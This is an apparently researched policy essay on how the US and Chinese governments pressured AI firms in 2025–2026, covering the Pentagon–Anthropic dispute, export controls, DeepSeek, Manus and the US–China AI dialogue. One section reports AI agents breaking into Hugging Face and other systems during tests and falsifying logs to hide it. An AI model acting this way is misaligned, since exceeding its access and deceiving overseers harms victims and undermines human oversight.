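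The state may become a more important customer for newer AI as well. The five-year plan supports AI for public security and internet control, and Janes reports that the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare for the Chinese military. Researchers have not yet shown whether such contracts improve companies' general-purpose models. The United States also buys AI for its military and police, so comparing the two countries depends partly on how large a share of the market these customers make up, and on what courts and voters let them do with AI.

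Much of AI Plus has little to do with one-party rule. South Korea has elected leaders, an ageing population and a large manufacturing sector, and its government also promotes AI in factories and public services. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies, while Beijing was telling its own companies to cancel Nvidia orders. An elected Chinese government would probably want a similar programme, but its police would find it harder to respond to protests by buying facial recognition, because the protesters could vote.

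## How each government presses its own AI companies

A government can influence a company by buying from it, as Chinese police did with facial recognition. In 2025 and 2026, the American and Chinese governments also used threats and bans against their own leading AI companies. The Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business after the company refused to let the military use its models without limits, and later made it withdraw two models for more than two weeks. Chinese officials celebrated DeepSeek while reportedly restricting its employees' travel. They also blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had moved it from China to Singapore.

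### What Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the agreement let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting AI attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it.

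In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude, and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

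The two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide on these uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little in practice. But Pentagon officials didn't want to argue with a supplier about whether an operation broke the contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

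On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise, he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

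Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military six months to phase it out. He called the company "radical left" and "woke" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

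Hegseth's ban was the bigger threat to Anthropic. Many large American companies sell to the military, and Hegseth wanted them to drop Anthropic even for unrelated work. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban. The company told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Trump and Hegseth had domestic reasons to punish Anthropic. It supported state AI laws that the White House opposed, and it was an easy target for a president who attacks "woke" companies. Hegseth could also show other suppliers what would happen if they refused his terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

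### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under each to a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
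| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| Effect | Permanent ban on enforcing the designation | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended all the measures on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and struck most of them down in August. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth announced the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but government lawyers later dropped that claim. On March 4, two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

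The D.C. Circuit based its decision on a broader law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think the 2018 act required bad intent, and that it was enough that Claude might refuse to do something during an operation. The judges cited Claude's refusal of some requests from researchers at a government agency, and a dispute between the two sides over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation. Both examples are fairly weak, because the agency had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and, according to Lin, Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

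The rulings conflict most on free speech. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. Government lawyers had a good argument for this, since Anthropic had called for regulation for years without losing any contracts. Lin's explanation fits the severity of the punishment better. The refusal was reason enough to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with the company.

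Pentagon supporters have reasonable concerns about the military depending on a supplier with a veto, but Lin's ruling already lets the Pentagon choose another supplier. A supporter can hold these concerns and still accept that Hegseth went too far. Thayer (2026) makes roughly this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that Anthropic might add new red lines later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

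The judges did not split strictly by party. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority. But another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented. At the hearing she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

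The Pentagon can currently stop using Claude and order contractors to keep it out of their work for the department. It can't enforce the wider boycott, and most of the agencies that cut off Anthropic can't enforce Trump's order. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products unless a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

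On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*), but three cases are little evidence for a forecast.

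Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would cover far more military work than the two restrictions in Lin's account. The military had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, even after the talks collapsed.

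### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

Other officials worked with Anthropic despite its dispute with the Pentagon. In April the company discussed its Mythos model with the White House, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. Two months later the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter," which Commerce can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access to the models by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.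 The law firm called this extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day, probably because it could not quickly tell which ones were foreign. It said the government had given no specifics about its security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Commerce authorised the models' release to certain trusted partners and ended the directive on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert records. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers to evaluate whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

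The letter was harder to challenge than Hegseth's designation. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Anthropic would also have lost customers every day while it waited for a judge. The government apparently withdrew the directive before any court ruled on it.

### DeepSeek as a national champion

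DeepSeek's relations with the Chinese government changed quickly in January 2025. On the day the company released its R1 model, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Four weeks later Liang joined executives from Huawei, Alibaba and other companies at a meeting with Xi Jinping. City governments and hospitals across China rushed to install DeepSeek's models.

The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports, and that officials in Zhejiang province were screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek. Both claims relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether High-Flyer held the passports on officials' orders or by its own choice.

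The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had also encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek apparently tried them because of this pressure, but it could not complete a successful training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, and the problems delayed the model. In 2026, officials allowed DeepSeek and other companies to buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s.

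Huawei wanted a famous customer, and provincial officials wanted to protect a company that made their province look successful. DeepSeek gained prestige and probably some protection from rival officials. It never objected in public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pressure was unwelcome.

### Manus and the sale to Meta

Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as research and data analysis, became popular in March 2025. Its founders were Chinese, and most of the early work took place in China. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in the company that spring, and the US Treasury asked whether the deal complied with American limits on investment in Chinese AI. That summer, Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed most of its staff in China. In December, Meta agreed to buy the company for more than $2 billion.

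China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with laws on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. In April the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it, without explaining its reasons in detail.

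US-China rivalry affected this case more clearly than it affected the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Chinese officials had reason to fear that other founders would build a company in China, move it to Singapore and sell it to an American buyer. If the sale of Manus had gone through, an American company would have gained its engineers as well as its product. But the prohibition also discourages foreign investors from funding future Chinese start-ups, which may eventually hurt China more than losing Manus would have.

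### Party committees, small shareholdings and exit bans

The Chinese government also has permanent ways to influence private companies. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. In a private company, the organisation gives party officials a channel for information and requests, but it does not formally run the business. Some of its members may also be senior managers.

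State investors also hold small stakes with special rights, often called "golden shares," in some internet companies. In 2021 a group that included a fund linked to the CAC took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The board seat matters because a 1% stake normally gives an investor almost no power. State-backed funds later took similar stakes in Alibaba subsidiaries. These arrangements mainly concern online content, and there is little public evidence that officials use them to direct AI research.

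Exit controls put pressure on individuals. Under a 2012 law, government departments can stop citizens from leaving the country if they decide the departure could endanger national security or interests. Officials don't need a conviction, and people sometimes learn of a ban only when they reach the airport.

These tools work partly because executives remember the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. After officials cancelled Ant's stock market listing, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). Alibaba said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity." Regulators also removed the ride-hailing company Didi from Chinese app stores days after it listed in New York, and Didi later left the exchange. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public life after criticising regulators. In February 2025 he was in the audience at Xi's meeting with Liang and the other executives, who could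 see that officials can both withdraw their favour and restore it.

### How the cases compare

| | Pentagon and Anthropic | June suspension | DeepSeek | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two supply chain laws and a presidential order | Letter under export control rules | None made public | Laws on foreign investment, technology exports and exit |
| Publicity | Public on both sides; emails and memos released in court | Anthropic announced it; government's detailed reasons not public | Praise in public; pressure known through foreign media | Review and prohibition in public; exit ban known through foreign media |
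| Could the company refuse? | Yes, but it lost military business | No; it complied the same day | Partly; it kept Nvidia chips for training | It left China, but officials blocked the sale |
| Remedy | A win in one court and a loss in another | Government withdrew the order after 18 days | None known | None known |

The two countries differ more in what a company could do after the government acted than in whether the government had a legal basis for acting. Three of the four cases had some public basis in law. American law gave Hegseth and Lutnick broad powers, and both used them in ways that surprised lawyers.

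### Is rivalry making the two governments alike?

One argument for convergence is that neither government can safely leave frontier AI in private hands. If a model can find weaknesses in an enemy's networks or help plan a battle, officials will want to be sure that their military can use it and that foreigners can't. As models improve, officials in both countries will probably want more control over the companies, the chips and the staff, whatever they think of private enterprise.

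Several events fit this argument. Hegseth threatened to compel a private company to supply its product, and Lutnick stopped its foreign employees from using models they may have helped build. Trump's post about Anthropic declared, "WE will decide the fate of our Country," and a Chinese official could have said the same about DeepSeek. The Trump administration has also acquired its own golden share, in U.S. Steel, and about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

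But rivalry with China appears to have played only a small part in the dispute. Trump and Hegseth announced the ban in posts about ideology, arrogance and who commands the military, and neither mentioned China. In its memo, the Pentagon complained about Anthropic's statements to the press and its questions about a military operation then under way. The June order covered citizens of Britain and Japan as much as those of China. A government worried only about China would also have had little reason to drive away one of its best suppliers.

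The American measures don't look like a single plan for control. Hegseth wanted to get rid of Anthropic while the White House was discussing Mythos with the company, and Lutnick then restricted a model that other agencies wanted to use. Chinese ministries also have conflicting aims, but they did not publicly contradict one another over Manus.

### How much courts, the press and customers matter

A critic of the convergence argument can point out that Anthropic refused a demand from the military, kept its two restrictions, sued the government and won an order protecting it within weeks. On November 19, 2026, it raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No Chinese AI company has openly refused a military demand and then sold its shares to the public.

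The court cases also let outsiders take sides. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, former judges, technology trade groups and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Alibaba's engineers would take a serious risk by doing the same for the founders of Manus. Because Lin's order quotes internal emails and memos, the public can compare the Pentagon's reasons with what its officials wrote at the time. Most information about the pressure on DeepSeek and the Manus exit ban comes from foreign newspapers and unnamed sources.

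Anthropic earned enough from other customers to refuse the Pentagon's money. That protection was weaker than it looks, because Hegseth's boycott was meant to scare those customers away. Lin's order stopped the boycott. Competition also made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude, because OpenAI and other companies would sell it their models.

The June suspension is the best evidence against this reply. Anthropic had lawyers, press attention and private customers, and it still withdrew both models on the day it received the letter. If the order had lasted a year, Anthropic might eventually have got a ruling, but by then competitors would have released better models. American courts protect a company best when the harm builds slowly enough for a judge to act.

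The critic is therefore mostly right about the Pentagon dispute, but the convergence argument is stronger on export controls. Even so, Anthropic could criticise the June order publicly, and its executives remained free to travel. The consequences of resisting fell on the company, whereas in the Manus case they fell on Xiao and Ji personally.

### What another government might have done

A different American president would probably have handled the Pentagon dispute less harshly. The military began using Claude under Biden, and Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause was new in 2026. A Democratic administration might still have dropped Anthropic if the two could not agree on terms, but it would have had little reason to call the company "woke" or organise a boycott. Some Republicans would probably not have done those things either.

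Compelling AI companies is less partisan. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to make them report on their most powerful models and the results of their safety tests. That was a much milder demand than Hegseth's, but it relied on the same law. A Democratic president alarmed by Mythos could also have sent Anthropic a letter like Lutnick's.

China had exit bans and party organisations in companies before Xi took power, although he has expanded the party's role in private business. Another Communist leader would quite possibly have reviewed the sale of Manus, and an elected Chinese government might have too, since democracies also stop foreigners from buying sensitive technology. The United States went further with TikTok in 2024, when Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app's American business or face a ban. ByteDance challenged the law up to the Supreme Court and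 lost, but its executives remained free to leave the United States.

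## The AI incidents of 2026 and the talks that followed

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting summarised by the US government-funded broadcaster VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

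The incidents were awkward for both governments. American politicians had often cited the race with China as a reason to leave AI companies alone, but these agents came from American laboratories. Chinese leaders had long said that AI must stay under human control, but they were also promoting agents across the economy through AI Plus.

### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to do the same, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right," the news agency ANI reported.

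Musk's support was surprising, because in May he had called Trump to argue against a 90-day review of new models. Zuckerberg had made the same argument in May and did not change his mind. He suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

Amodei's proposals are harder to carry out when more parties have to agree. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but if it slows its research alone, it may lose customers and staff to competitors. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law unless the government permits the agreement. If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies gain time to catch up. A serious slowdown would therefore need help from the US government and probably from China's.

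Trump refused, and by September 14 he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to Axios. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that he had also asked American companies not to slow down, because he wanted to stay ahead of China. Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed.

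Trump had domestic reasons to resist a forced slowdown. Investors had bet enormous sums on AI companies continuing to grow, and slowing them shortly before an election could have hurt the stock market. Some of his advisers also opposed regulation on principle. But most voters wanted more regulation, Democrats were campaigning against AI companies, and Bessent already worried about what AI-driven hacking could do to banks. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower pace, it also became harder to say that only people hostile to the industry wanted a slowdown.

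### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, five weeks before the midterms, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to oversee this work. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding."

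The accord partly meets Amodei's request for outside scrutiny but does not limit how fast companies may advance. This compromise was convenient for Trump because he could show voters that he had acted, without having to ask Congress for a law or tell investors to expect slower growth. The companies avoided binding rules when they had little public sympathy.

The administration might still punish a company that ignored the accord. In June it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within a day, using powers that Congress had created for export controls. Companies know that Trump could use such powers against one that embarrassed him. This threat makes the accord stronger than an ordinary voluntary promise, but enforcement could depend more on a company's relations with the president than on how safe its models are.

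The accord's value will depend largely on the auditors. Auditors who can examine unreleased models and publish their findings could discover a problem before an agent escapes, but those who only check that a company has followed its own procedures probably could not. The companies are due to appoint their auditors by the end of 2026.

In October, Trump chose an intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which suggests that he sees AI accidents mainly as a security problem. The force's report should arrive in early February 2027. Rivalries inside the administration continued after the force was created, and Bessent and Lutnick were still fighting over chip exports in November.

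### Trump's softer words in November

After the Republicans lost Congress, Trump began to speak more favourably about regulation. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he told reporters on November 20 that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails." He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes." He said he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value."

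The election is one possible reason for the change. Another is that Trump had just come from a friendly meeting with Xi and wanted to show that it had achieved something. He did not describe any specific regulation, and he said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins." His response to a bill with binding duties, such as the FRONTIER Act, would be much better evidence of whether he has changed his mind.

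### How Beijing responded

Xi was more willing than Trump to talk about risks, though he did not endorse a slowdown. At the White House on September 24, he said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control and prevent its misuse, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also said that they should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other," which was probably a complaint about American chip controls.

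Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI alone was only partly right. Neither leader wanted to slow development, but China already had binding rules on generative AI, and Xi presented human control as something governments must ensure.

China has usually preferred to discuss AI in larger groups. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The Trump administration strongly dislikes such ideas. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control." Bilateral talks suited the Americans and still let Xi present China as an equal of the United States.

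Chinese law already required companies to report some of the harm that an escaped agent might cause. Since November 2025 the CAC has required most operators of computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. But the CAC designed these rules for attacks and failures that damage a company's own systems, so they fit poorly when an agent escapes from a laboratory without damaging it and breaks into someone else's network. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, China's main guidance on loss of control was the voluntary framework of September 2025.

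Chinese companies had little commercial reason to join Amodei's call. They were months behind, so a pause by American companies alone would have helped them catch up. A pause that included them would have kept them behind, unless it lasted longer for the Americans.

Some of the discussion in China went further than the governments had. On November 24, the Chinese business publication Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) by Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who had argued that racing to deregulate makes both countries less safe. The article argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Its publication shows that Chinese readers could see a case for shared duties, but it is not evidence that officials supported one.

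### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks before, in Geneva in May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round.

Biden and Xi did reach one agreement before Biden left office. In Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to be planning to give that decision to a computer, so neither had to give up much to make the promise. But both governments published it, which made it harder for either to deny later.

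The 2026 talks started among trade officials. On September 20 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI. The Americans proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

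China's commerce ministry later described those talks as the first session of a new AI dialogue led by He and Bessent. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that the two sides had set it up under their existing mechanism for trade talks. This arrangement helps because Bessent and He already know each other and can reach their presidents quickly. However, He's career was in economic planning, while the CAC and the military know more about dangerous AI models and autonomous weapons. A trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, because the same two officials lead both.

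Xi's state visit followed from September 23 to 25. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the visit as marked "more by pomp than substance," and the agreement on AI was one of its few new results. The two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

### What the two governments published

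The American and Chinese statements from September are nearly identical in substance, but each government used its own name for the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) contains the American version, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American version beside the text from China's State Council. The table also includes what each side said after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November.

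| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | Bessent said humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |
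| Military use, after Shenzhen | Bessent ruled out autonomy for "major military actions" | Not mentioned |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," but Chinese officials kept writing "AI." Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin on the agreement, also uses only "AI." The disagreement is mostly about prestige, because Trump can claim that he renamed the technology and Xi does not have to adopt his word. But it could cause confusion in an emergency, because someone who took "super intelligence" literally might think the agreement did not cover an ordinary agent attacking a hospital.

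Neither government defined an "incident." Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Governments would handle these very differently. A company whose model has been stolen may not want to tell anyone, especially the country it suspects.

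### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three days earlier Washington had released its rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. In *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the AI dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command" of them.

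On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions," and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

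These are different promises. If a general orders an attack using drones that choose their own targets, the attack satisfies Bessent's last promise because a human started the operation. But it breaks his first promise if no human approves the individual targets. Whether it breaks the second is unclear, because Bessent did not explain what makes an action "major." Many of the hardest questions about autonomous weapons concern what happens after a commander has ordered an attack.

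China did not confirm Bessent's account in its main report of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control," but does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's wording in private, or Bessent may have applied a general remark about human control to weapons. The White House did not respond to the Epoch Times' questions about the agreement before the newspaper published Frudd's article.

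If Bessent is right, the understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the public evidence for it is weaker, because both governments published the Lima commitment, while only Bessent has described this one in detail. Bessent also reported a "very robust discussion" in Shenzhen about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, and Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The declaration did not settle how their armed forces may use AI.

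The understanding would probably require little change from the Pentagon. American policy already calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each shot. Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on September 30, less than two months before Shenzhen, and Bessent gave no sign that Trump would cancel it. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility in military AI, but neither has passed.

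Bessent insisted that the understanding would not affect the AI race. He told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that American laboratories were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that any AI attack people saw came from Chinese models, but the attack on Hugging Face did not. Blaming Chinese models may have helped him present cooperation to Republicans as a way of managing China, but it does not explain why Washington needed a channel for accidents at its own companies.

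### Whether the November session happened and the channel works

The summit in Shenzhen and the next session of the AI dialogue were apparently separate events. In September, The Korea Times had expected the "next exchange" to be the leaders' meeting. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, said the two governments had set the session for November 27, eight days after Trump and Xi met. On November 24, Caixin still described the session as forthcoming. Both reports came before the planned date, so they show that the governments intended to meet, but not that they did.

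The evidence on the incident channel is also limited to plans. Bessent wanted either side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled these details privately, but they had not shown that the channel could carry a warning.

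Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, explained to VOA what a working channel would need.

1. Each country must require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to the government.
2. The two governments must agree on how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other.
3. Each government needs technical staff who can handle the reports, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions.

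The United States has not fully met the first condition. California and New York have passed reporting laws, but companies report to state officials and may have days to do so. Even a strict deadline has limits, because a company can report only what it knows. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese defenders might have spent a week watching for more attacks from the United States while American officials honestly denied any involvement.

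The channel could still help in that case. Chinese officials could describe the intrusion, and American officials could then ask each laboratory whether its agents were involved. Christopher LaRoche considered a similar situation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and thought it unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A government attacking deliberately could also call and claim that an agent had escaped.

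To convince the other side, the caller would have to share evidence, such as records of what the agents did. Those records could reveal how a company's models work or which weaknesses the models had found in other people's software. The records might also be wrong, since the agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify the logs. Triolo said that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

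Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said the leaders should hear quickly about either if it affected the systems that control nuclear weapons. Her colleague Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such a high threshold would avoid most arguments about what to report, but it would also exclude near misses, which are often the best warning of a larger accident.

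### What Trump and Xi gained at home

Trump could tell voters that he had acted on AI without passing a law or slowing American companies. He could also use good relations with Xi to seek farm exports. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states after the Republicans' election losses, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Many Republican politicians care more about farmers than about an incident channel, and AI talks were easier to hold while trade relations were calm.

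Chan thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. A president who believes he is comfortably ahead can present talks as a sign of strength, whereas the usual argument is that the risk of China overtaking the United States is a reason to reject any joint restraint. Trump has cited the race with China to refuse limits at home and the American lead to defend talking to Xi, so his beliefs about China do not determine what he will do.

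Xi's main goal was to stop the United States from adding more chip restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She argued that Chinese officials had noticed the divisions in the American government and had good reason to preserve Xi's relationship with Trump. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new rule on remote access, but retaliating with rare earths would have endangered the trade truce, which runs until January 10, 2027.

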